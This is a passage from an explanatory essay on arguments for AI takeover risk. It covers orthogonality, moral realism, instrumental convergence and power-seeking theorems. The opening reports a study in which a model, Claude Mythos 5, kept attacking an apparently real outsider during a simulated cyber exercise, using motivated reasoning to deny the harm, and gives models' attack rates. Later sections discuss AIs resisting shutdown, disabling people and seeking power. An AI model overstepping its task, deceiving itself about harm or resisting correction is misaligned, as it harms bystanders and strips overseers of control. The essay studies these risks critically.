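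The researchers tested the model in two ways from each edited summary. In some trials, they let it continue the task for up to 50 turns while another AI made up realistic results for its actions, so that nothing reached the outside world. In others, they asked it about the situation, for example whether continuing the attack would harm a real person.

Adding information changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not its behaviour. With about four added pieces of information, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials.

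The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 trials. The prohibition worked most of the time, although the information explaining the reason for it had not worked at all. The researchers note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system prompt rather than from a summary, and a model might give it more weight there.

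Other models besides Mythos 5 had this gap. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

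### Excuses that all point one way

"Knows but doesn't care" fits part of this evidence, since the model could identify the harm and went ahead anyway. But the phrase suggests that the model considers the harm and gives it no weight, while the written reasoning often doesn't mention the harm at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the trials with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

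When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking he wasn't. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 types of clearly invalid argument. A common one was that the maintainer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which is normal in human programmers' projects. Another was that the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

In one of its arguments, the model reasoned that responsible organisers would never have it attack an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. It was right about what the organisers would oppose, which is the kind of understanding the common-sense objection relies on. But it took their opposition as evidence that the attack was permitted, when it should have taken it as a reason to stop.

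Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern either, because Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. Anthropic found similar "biased reasoning" in separate incidents.

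The researchers suspect that training is the cause. Rewarding a model for completing tasks may favour reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, whether or not they are true. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. It is also unclear how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. The excuses might have caused the attacks, or the model might have learned to produce them alongside a decision it had in effect already made.

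On either account, the third step of the objection fails. It assumes that a system will act on what it knows. Mythos 5 could answer a direct question correctly and still act as if the answer were different. People do this too. A driver who is late for work may speed past a school, even though he would say it was dangerous if asked.

### When understanding does restrain a model

Other models did better, and their reasons for holding back matter as much as how often they held back. The same researchers built 100 simulated exercises in which a model could attack an outsider to complete its task. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and what reasons it gave for not doing so.

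| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
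| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same score for different reasons. Opus 5 usually stopped because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, as the common-sense objection predicts. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met obstacles or expected to. A more skilful model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might get past those obstacles, so greater capability could make behaviour worse.

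The figures need careful interpretation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have treated the exercise as unreal. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, which makes their low scores harder to interpret. All the scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, and models may behave differently in other kinds of work.

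Even so, the table counts against a strong version of "knows but doesn't care", which says that understanding would never restrain an AI, because it apparently did restrain several models. Mythos 5 had much the same understanding available but usually didn't act on it, so the difference probably comes from how the companies trained their models rather than from what the models knew.

### The danger that common sense removes

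Common sense protects people from misread instructions, and Pinker is right that stories about flooded towns give a poor picture of advanced AI. But common sense doesn't protect people from a system that understands an instruction and disregards it, or from one that can recognise a harm but doesn't consider it while working. Mythos 5 failed in this way while trying to finish a task people had given it, and it did not try to take over anything.

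The objection starts from the claim that a badly confused machine is unlikely to outwit humanity. If that's true, misreadings were never a likely route to takeover, and removing them can't lower the risk by much.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems are able to take over and there is a 10% chance that one tries: 6% because it misreads its instructions, and 4% because it understands them and disregards them. Suppose also that a system that misread its instructions would succeed 5% of the time, and one that understood them 40% of the time. The risk of takeover is then 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.40, or 1.9%. If common sense eliminates every misreading, the chance of an attempt falls from 10% to 4%, but the risk of takeover falls only from 1.9% to 1.6%.

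## Does greater intelligence bring better goals?

A system can understand its instructions perfectly and still disregard them, but perhaps a far more intelligent one would see that it shouldn't. It might, for example, question whether paper clips were worth making before it turned the world into them. If so, intelligence corrects goals, the second linking assumption is false, and AI systems should become safer as they approach superintelligence.

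Suppose an adviser's only aim is to get a port built quickly, and her fastest plan would poison a fishing village's water. She can state every moral objection to the plan more clearly than the villagers or any philosopher, and she still carries it out. People who expect intelligence to bring better goals have to believe either that such advisers couldn't exist or that they would be rare.

### The orthogonality thesis

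In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

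The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complex goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, the adviser's belief that her plan is wrong won't stop her unless she also wants to avoid doing wrong. But Bostrom doesn't rely on this view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for the port could outweigh them.

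Bostrom also leaves open whether the adviser is rational in some richer sense. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, and that skill is what makes an agent powerful.

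In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong gives a good argument that such minds are possible. Suppose engineers could build an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately predicts the results of any decision. They could connect it to a much simpler program that queries the oracle about each option and picks whichever gets the port built soonest. The combined system would be a superintelligent port-builder with no interest in the village. An oracle with morals might refuse to answer, but anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why nobody could ever build one that answers.

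Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, makes a similar argument about payment. If a mind could work out how to make vast numbers of paper clips in return for a large enough fee, a mind that wanted paper clips for their own sake could work it out too. According to the article, the argument could fail if only a mind with some defect in its self-reflection could go on wanting paper clips, and that defect limited its intelligence.

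### From possible to likely

We can't infer from the orthogonality thesis how often training would produce an adviser like this one. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. The takeover argument requires a claim about likelihood as well as possibility, because the risk depends on the chance that some capable system attempts a takeover.

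*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that bad goals are possible from two stronger claims. One is that there is a substantial chance of bad goals. The other is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so that a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival. In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. With the question reworded, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible.

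Developers train AI on human writing, reward the behaviour they want and have strong reasons to avoid building something that kills them. The near-certainty claim instead assumes that building an AI is like drawing a mind at random from an enormous range, only a tiny part of which is friendly to people. Developers' efforts may fail, but the size of that range doesn't show how often they will.

Critics also sometimes confuse the two claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paper-clip scenario "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That is a fair doubt about how real systems will develop, but the possibility claim doesn't require the two to be separate in every mind. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) treats a language model's grasp of ethics as evidence against the thesis, but a system can understand ethics very well without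 having good goals, as the adviser does.

Even if misalignment is likely, it might not be dangerous. Thorstad points out that a system would count as misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. For a takeover, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss. Thorstad thinks the known failures of training are much less severe than this. His point shows that imperfect training isn't enough on its own to establish a takeover risk, but it doesn't show that severe failures are improbable.

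### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They think the usual argument for concern depends on using the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
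2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, but at a much higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense of "intelligence". But because the two senses differ, the premises can't be combined to support the conclusion.

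They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A system with far more general intelligence should be able to do the same, so the second premise becomes doubtful.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to take a wider view. It might notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a program that could think of all this could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

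They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking which battles are worth fighting. An adviser able to outmanoeuvre a government would have to think like the general, and could therefore ask whether the port was worth the loss of a village.

### Why reflection might change nothing

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could ask such questions, but argues that it would answer them according to the goal it already has. The adviser has no other standard for judging whether one goal is better than another, so she asks which goal would get the port built sooner. Caring about the village would slow her down, so she decides against it.

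Häggström expects a superintelligence to change its final goal only in unusual situations. In his example, a more powerful AI orders a paper-clip maximiser to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paper clip it can find. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and preserve a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips. The maximiser agrees because doing so leads to more paper clips.

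He also questions whether some thoughts are out of a Go program's reach. A superintelligent one could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. It will conclude that the killing isn't bad if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", but it may well conclude that it is if "bad" means "leaves the world with less pleasure and more suffering". Even then, its reaction will be "Yes, but so what", because it cares only about Go.

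This reply defeats the charge that the argument needs two senses of "intelligence". General intelligence can include the ability to reason about ethics, and both premises can use "intelligence" in that sense. The second premise then means that a mind with this ability could still have almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon show that the adviser could question her goal, but not that she would find a reason to give it up.

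Part of their objection still holds, because Häggström's reply works best for an agent with a single clear goal that determines every choice. People have many conflicting desires, and reflection can change which ones they act on. AI systems trained on the writing of millions of people may be similar. If the adviser also cared a little about fairness, thinking hard about the village might change her mind. But she might instead use her intelligence to explain the unfairness away, much as Claude Mythos 5 found bad reasons to believe that its target wasn't a real person.

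An agent's reluctance to change its goals can also protect good ones. In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward. An AI that cared about people would have the same kind of reason to keep caring as it became more intelligent.

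### Would a superintelligence discover moral truths?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are correct, the adviser might find a standard outside her own goals. Sekatskaya compares morality with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who check the same proof should all reach the same result. She thinks that if moral truths are like that, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will agree about values.

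But agreeing about the truth isn't the same as wanting the same things. For moral knowledge to make a superintelligence good, three claims have to be true, a combination that Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- Objective moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

The third claim is a demanding form of internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by Leonard Dung, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share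 is probably lower. An argument that needs both views therefore relies on a minority position, though a survey can't settle whether that position is correct.

The adviser looks like a counterexample to internalism, since she says the plan is wrong but feels no reluctance. Internalists usually answer that she isn't making a sincere moral judgement and may only be reporting what other people call wrong. But as Dung points out, this answer changes how we describe her, not what she does. The plan still poisons the village, and we still have no assurance that a superintelligence would make sincere moral judgements.

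Many internalists hold a weaker view, which offers even less reassurance. Some think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or fully rational, and an AI might be neither. Others think stronger desires can outweigh this motivation. Sekatskaya herself says recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, because a free agent must be able to do wrong.

A more promising argument is about how minds learn. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that sensitivity to a situation's moral features develops together with sensitivity to its other features. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers couldn't easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence, so intelligent AIs that ignored moral considerations would be possible but rare.

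Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning doesn't determine what a system wants. This is a good answer if Railton means only that intelligent systems will reason well about morality. It doesn't refute him if he means that systems come to care about people as they learn to understand them, because that is a claim about what training produces.

Dung also offers some evidence on that question from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Developers can train skilled systems with almost any reward. Some video-game programs have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points, because their developers chose the reward badly. This suggests that skill doesn't require a sensible goal. But playing a video game takes far less understanding of people than managing a port does, and Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could produce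 broad, real-world competence.

Someone who gives the Tall Order a modest chance of being true can lower their estimate of the risk only modestly. Suppose they put the chance of a takeover attempt at 10% if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true. If they give the Tall Order a 20% chance of being true, the overall chance of an attempt is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%.

### When convergence would be bad news

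Armstrong (2012) points out in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* that if every superintelligence ended up with the same, morally correct goals, its makers would have no control over the goals it finally settled on.

Armstrong uses this in his longer paper to argue against convergence. Criminals who wanted a ruthless adviser would do everything they could to keep her ruthless as she grew more intelligent. If convergence were inevitable, all their efforts would fail even if they knew about the problem in advance, which Armstrong finds very hard to believe.

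Lack of control is a problem for anyone who hopes that superintelligence will discover the true morality but also wants people to decide what it does. It need not trouble a moral realist who trusts the true morality more than human orders. The adviser, for example, would refuse to poison the village even if a government minister told her to. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that people who expect convergence tend to welcome it.

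Convergence on the true morality would be bad for people if that morality didn't favour them. Häggström notes that Bostrom, in a later book, raised the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters. If so, a superintelligence would have a moral reason to convert all the matter it could, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and nobody could talk it out of this or reprogram it.

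Convergence could also come too late to prevent harm. Another commenter on Armstrong's post noted that an AI might destroy the Earth before it reached the true morality.

Losing control would therefore be harmless only if the true morality protected people and the AI reached it before it could do serious damage. That morality would also have to protect people's right to run their own affairs. Otherwise, a well-meaning superintelligence might still take over against their wishes.

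Häggström also describes a middle possibility, which he credits to Armstrong. Reflection might lead AI systems to one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where they start. Developers couldn't choose a superintelligence's goals freely, but they could influence which set it reached. An adviser who began with some concern for the villagers might come to protect them, while one who began with almost none might become more ruthless. Small differences in early training could therefore lead to large differences in a superintelligence's eventual goals.

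## Would AI systems with many different goals seek power?

Even an AI with very strange goals would pose no takeover threat if it had no reason to seek power. Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker think people expect machines to want power mainly because humans often do. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They say animals evolved a survival instinct because it helped them pass on their genes, while AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve one.

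Zador and LeCun point to other intelligent animals. Female orangutans live mostly alone and don't seek dominance, and female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species sometimes fight over mates, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun later wrote that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, and that people will design AI to resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

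In the Popular Science extract, Pinker also argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. He says engineers could just as easily build a system that thinks like the shmoos, cartoon creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Some researchers doubt that AI will stay free of evolutionary pressure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry disputes the arguments of a recent paper that warns of "evolvable AI". But the main reply to LeCun and Pinker doesn't depend on evolution, because it accepts that AI may have no built-in desire for power.

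### Power as a means

A mother who wants a cure for her son's rare disease may spend years raising money and lobbying ministers. She may dislike both, but money and influence make a cure more likely. An AI could similarly seek power because it would help the AI achieve some other goal.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008 using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) recounts that he expected such a robot to resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. Bostrom generalised the idea into the claim of instrumental convergence. His list of widely useful means includes survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

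LeCun's article led to a public argument with Stuart Russell, recorded in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a simplified world in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

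LeCun replied that the robot would lose its reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and could add more when they noticed new problems. If all this failed, he said, a second AI built only to stop rogue machines would win. Zador objected that attacking people would be a poor plan because they might retaliate. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural choice.

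Russell answered the charge of stupidity by pointing to LeCun's own remark that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this to show that a capable company had given a powerful system the wrong objective.

Russell is right that dangerous behaviour doesn't require a desire to dominate. But his example can't show how common such behaviour would be, because he chose a robot that has a single goal and loses nothing by pressing a button. LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is relevant because a system that can finish its goal quickly has only a brief reason to stay in control.

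LeCun also argued that goals pursued only as a means to something else motivate behaviour much more weakly than built-in goals, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. The orangutan comparison is weak evidence, because an orangutan that lives alone on fruit has little to gain from ruling other orangutans, whereas an AI might gain a great deal from controlling factories or computers.

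### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to determine mathematically how common power-seeking would be. A small example illustrates the main idea.

Suppose a robot is standing in a hallway. If it turns left, someone switches it off permanently. If it turns right, it can go on to the kitchen, the garden or the garage and stay there. The robot's goal is a ranking of these four outcomes, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings.

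| Outcome ranked highest | Number of rankings | Best turn |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 6 | Left |
| Kitchen | 6 | Right |
| Garden | 6 | Right |
| Garage | 6 | Right |

If all 24 rankings are equally likely, the chance that the robot turns right and stays on is 18/24, or 75%. The robot usually stays on because only one of the four outcomes requires it to be off, even though none of the rankings includes a general wish to survive.

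The theorem covers a much wider class of environments, called Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states and actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many other states. Turner and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions if the agent is maximizing its average reward over the long run.

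The proof starts with any goal that makes being switched off the best outcome. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen gives a new goal that sends the robot to the kitchen. Swapping with the garden or the garage instead gives two more goals that keep the robot on. Each goal that makes shutdown the best outcome therefore has three counterparts that keep the robot on, and no two of these shutdown goals share a counterpart.

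Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward an agent can earn starting from state s, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. The formula averages over many possible goals. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3.

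No real AI is perfectly optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its goal, can change which kind of outcome it brings about. An agent that always chooses shutdown, whatever its goal, isn't retargetable. Many imperfect decision-makers are retargetable, and the swapping argument still works for them.

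Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about exploring a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm called DQN explored so poorly that it never learned to leave the first room, whichever items its trainers rewarded. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could find its way through the game, so changing the rewards could change where it went. They speculate that more impressive training methods are generally more retargetable. If so, weak systems accept shutdown partly because they can't work out how to avoid it, and more capable systems may work it out.

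### What the theorem assumes about goals

The theorem counts goals, and to get a probability from that count we also have to say how likely each goal is. The 75% in the hallway example depended on treating all 24 rankings as equally likely. If developers instead train the robot to accept shutdown and succeed 95% of the time, the chance that it turns right is 5%, even though turning right is still the better choice under 18 of the 24 rankings.

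Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, although they think it may be hard to avoid goals that reward harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained system may not pursue the reward its trainers used, because rewards shape its behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal.

Later work tried to count only the goals that training could plausibly produce. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023, according to Clark, that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Considering only these goals is a better starting point than considering every possible goal, because it excludes systems that would have failed in training. But many goals could still fit the same training, and the result depends on an assumption about which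 one the agent learns.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

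Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So an agent might not pursue something even if it would help with its goals. Thorstad does work for a salary, but he doesn't want to rule the world, and few people do, even among those who would like more influence.

The takeover argument depends on the third claim. It requires systems with severe defects, which care far too little about people losing power or far too much about something else. Thorstad finds little evidence that training will produce such systems, because the known failures of training are much milder and many of the standard examples involve very simple systems.

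Thorstad also raises three objections to the theorem. One is that showing that agents avoid shutdown would mainly help explain why people couldn't easily stop a system already intent on disempowering them. It wouldn't show that systems would set out to disempower people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In their sense of power, an agent could gain power to save the whales or benefit humanity.

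This objection is mostly right, but it understates the importance of shutdown. If an AI resists shutdown to finish some harmless task, people have already lost one way of correcting it. Clark argues that even an AI that wants people to flourish, and so has a reason not to kill them, may still have a reason to make sure they never use their power to override it. That could amount to a takeover in which people live comfortably. His argument applies only to systems that treat their goals as settled. A system that was unsure of its goals might welcome being overruled, since it could learn from the correction what it had got wrong.

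In another objection, Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state the agent might do something like count sheep. Suppose turning left in the hallway now leads to nine such states, while turning right still leads to three rooms. Nine of the 12 outcomes are then on the left, so if every ranking is equally likely, the robot has a 75% chance of turning left.

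If this works, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it doesn't, the likely reason is that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one flock of sheep and counting another. In that case, the number of outcomes on each side isn't a good guide to what agents will do. Thorstad leans towards this second answer, which is more persuasive. Dividing the kitchen into nine places to stand would also change the count again without changing the robot.

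Thorstad's last objection is that the goals that result from swapping an AI's rewards might be ones its training would almost never produce. He, for example, would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two outcomes would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more value systems that favour crime, but it would barely change the chance that he commits a crime.

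This is his strongest objection, because it challenges the step from counting goals to predicting behaviour. His positive case for reassurance is weaker. He argues that a superintelligence could reliably conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning and training data were imperfect. That may be true, but the system would also need a motive to act on that conclusion, and training would have to supply it.

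### What random desires favour

Even if an AI's desires were random, it might not seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that assumption for the sake of argument and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia. He supposes we have no reason to expect her to like one possible future more than another, and that learning how much she likes some futures doesn't help us predict how much she likes the rest. He then works out what she would probably choose if she were perfectly rational.

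Gallow makes much the same distinction as Thorstad between what is useful and what is worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more and might fail. An AI asked to fetch milk as soon as possible would be foolish to spend a year gathering resources first.

When Sia faces a single choice between two options, Gallow proves that she is equally likely to prefer either. He does find three biases in other situations:

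- She tends to choose options that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to many different futures, its good and bad possibilities tend to average out, so it is less often her favourite. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, her chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
- She tends to keep her desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose freely between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. If each of the three possible results is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
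- She tends to choose options that allow more choices later. If a game offers one of five prizes each day and ends when she takes one, she will skip the first day's prize unless it happens to be her favourite. With five equally likely favourites, she waits 80% of the time.

The preference for later choices fits the hallway example, where turning right lets the robot choose among three rooms. But Gallow points out that preferring later choices isn't the same as preferring survival. He imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, Sia is likely to play. The example is artificial, since staying alive normally gives an agent more choices, but it shows why we need to know what decision an AI is facing.

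Gallow also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but very unlikely to do either.

He also proves that if Sia's desires are random and she has three options, the chance of her choosing any given one is at least 25%. That would be alarming if one of the three were a takeover, but the minimum halves with each extra option. With ten options it is only about 0.2%, so it gives little information about a system that could do many different things.

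Philosophers also disagree about some of the biases. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals. Gallow's assumption that Sia's attitudes to different futures are unrelated is also questionable, because an agent that likes a future with a million paper clips will probably like one with 999,999.

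Clark argues from what most long-term goals require, which avoids assumptions about random desires. If a goal takes ten years to achieve and the AI has to keep working on it, shutting the AI down after one year makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. That gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown. But Clark concedes that the argument doesn't show how strong the reason is, so we can't use it to predict whether the AI would resist.

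### Why near-absolute power is different

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. Like Gallow, he considers a rational agent with randomly generated goals, but he assumes less about how the goals vary. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

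In Tarsney's framework, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. Someone who can set a project's chance of success anywhere from 20% to 80% has more power over it than someone limited to 40% to 60%. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that keeps all its existing possibilities and adds new ones. If the new option expands the possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

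But real choices usually involve giving something up. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets it rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. Which is more useful depends on how demanding the agent is. An easy-to-please agent likes every outcome but one, and a hard-to-please agent likes only one.

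| Chance of an outcome the agent likes | With the veto | With the boost | With absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-please agent | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Hard-to-please agent | 33% | 50% | 100% |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto and the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost, so we can't say which option an agent would treat as more power without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

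Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. In the last column of the table, both agents get what they want, so neither would prefer a lesser kind of power. Complete certainty is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of such power than about an AI in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope to control everything and seeking power is risky.

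The third linking assumption, that varied goals lead to power-seeking, depends partly on capability. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60% of what it wants if it cooperates with people. A successful takeover would give it 100%, and a failed one nothing. If it cares only about how much it gets on average, it will attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above 60%. With the same goals, it would cooperate at a 10% chance of success and attempt a takeover at 70%.

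Greater capability can also reduce an AI's incentive to attempt a takeover. A more capable AI may get more through cooperation, perhaps because people pay well for its work. If it expects to achieve 95% of what it wants that way, a takeover is worth attempting only if it has at least a 95% chance of success. An AI with modest goals might expect to achieve that much through cooperation from the start. If an AI's rivals become more capable at the same rate, its chance of gaining near-absolute power may not rise at all.

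Tarsney's argument also leaves open whether an AI that gained power would take it from people. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can gain control only partly at the expense of another. This would be true of a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human wishes.

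Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Training could give them good values or an aversion to seeking power, and he isn't sure how much weight the overall argument for catastrophe deserves. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Would a few extreme systems be enough?

Someone who accepts Thorstad's criticisms could reply that his third claim, that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, is stronger than the takeover argument needs. One such agent might be enough for a takeover. Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking is likewise only that some misaligned systems would seek power.

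A simple calculation can make this reply look strong. Suppose each system has only a 0.1% chance of having sufficiently extreme goals. If companies build 1,000 such systems and their goals are independent, the chance that at least one has such goals is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

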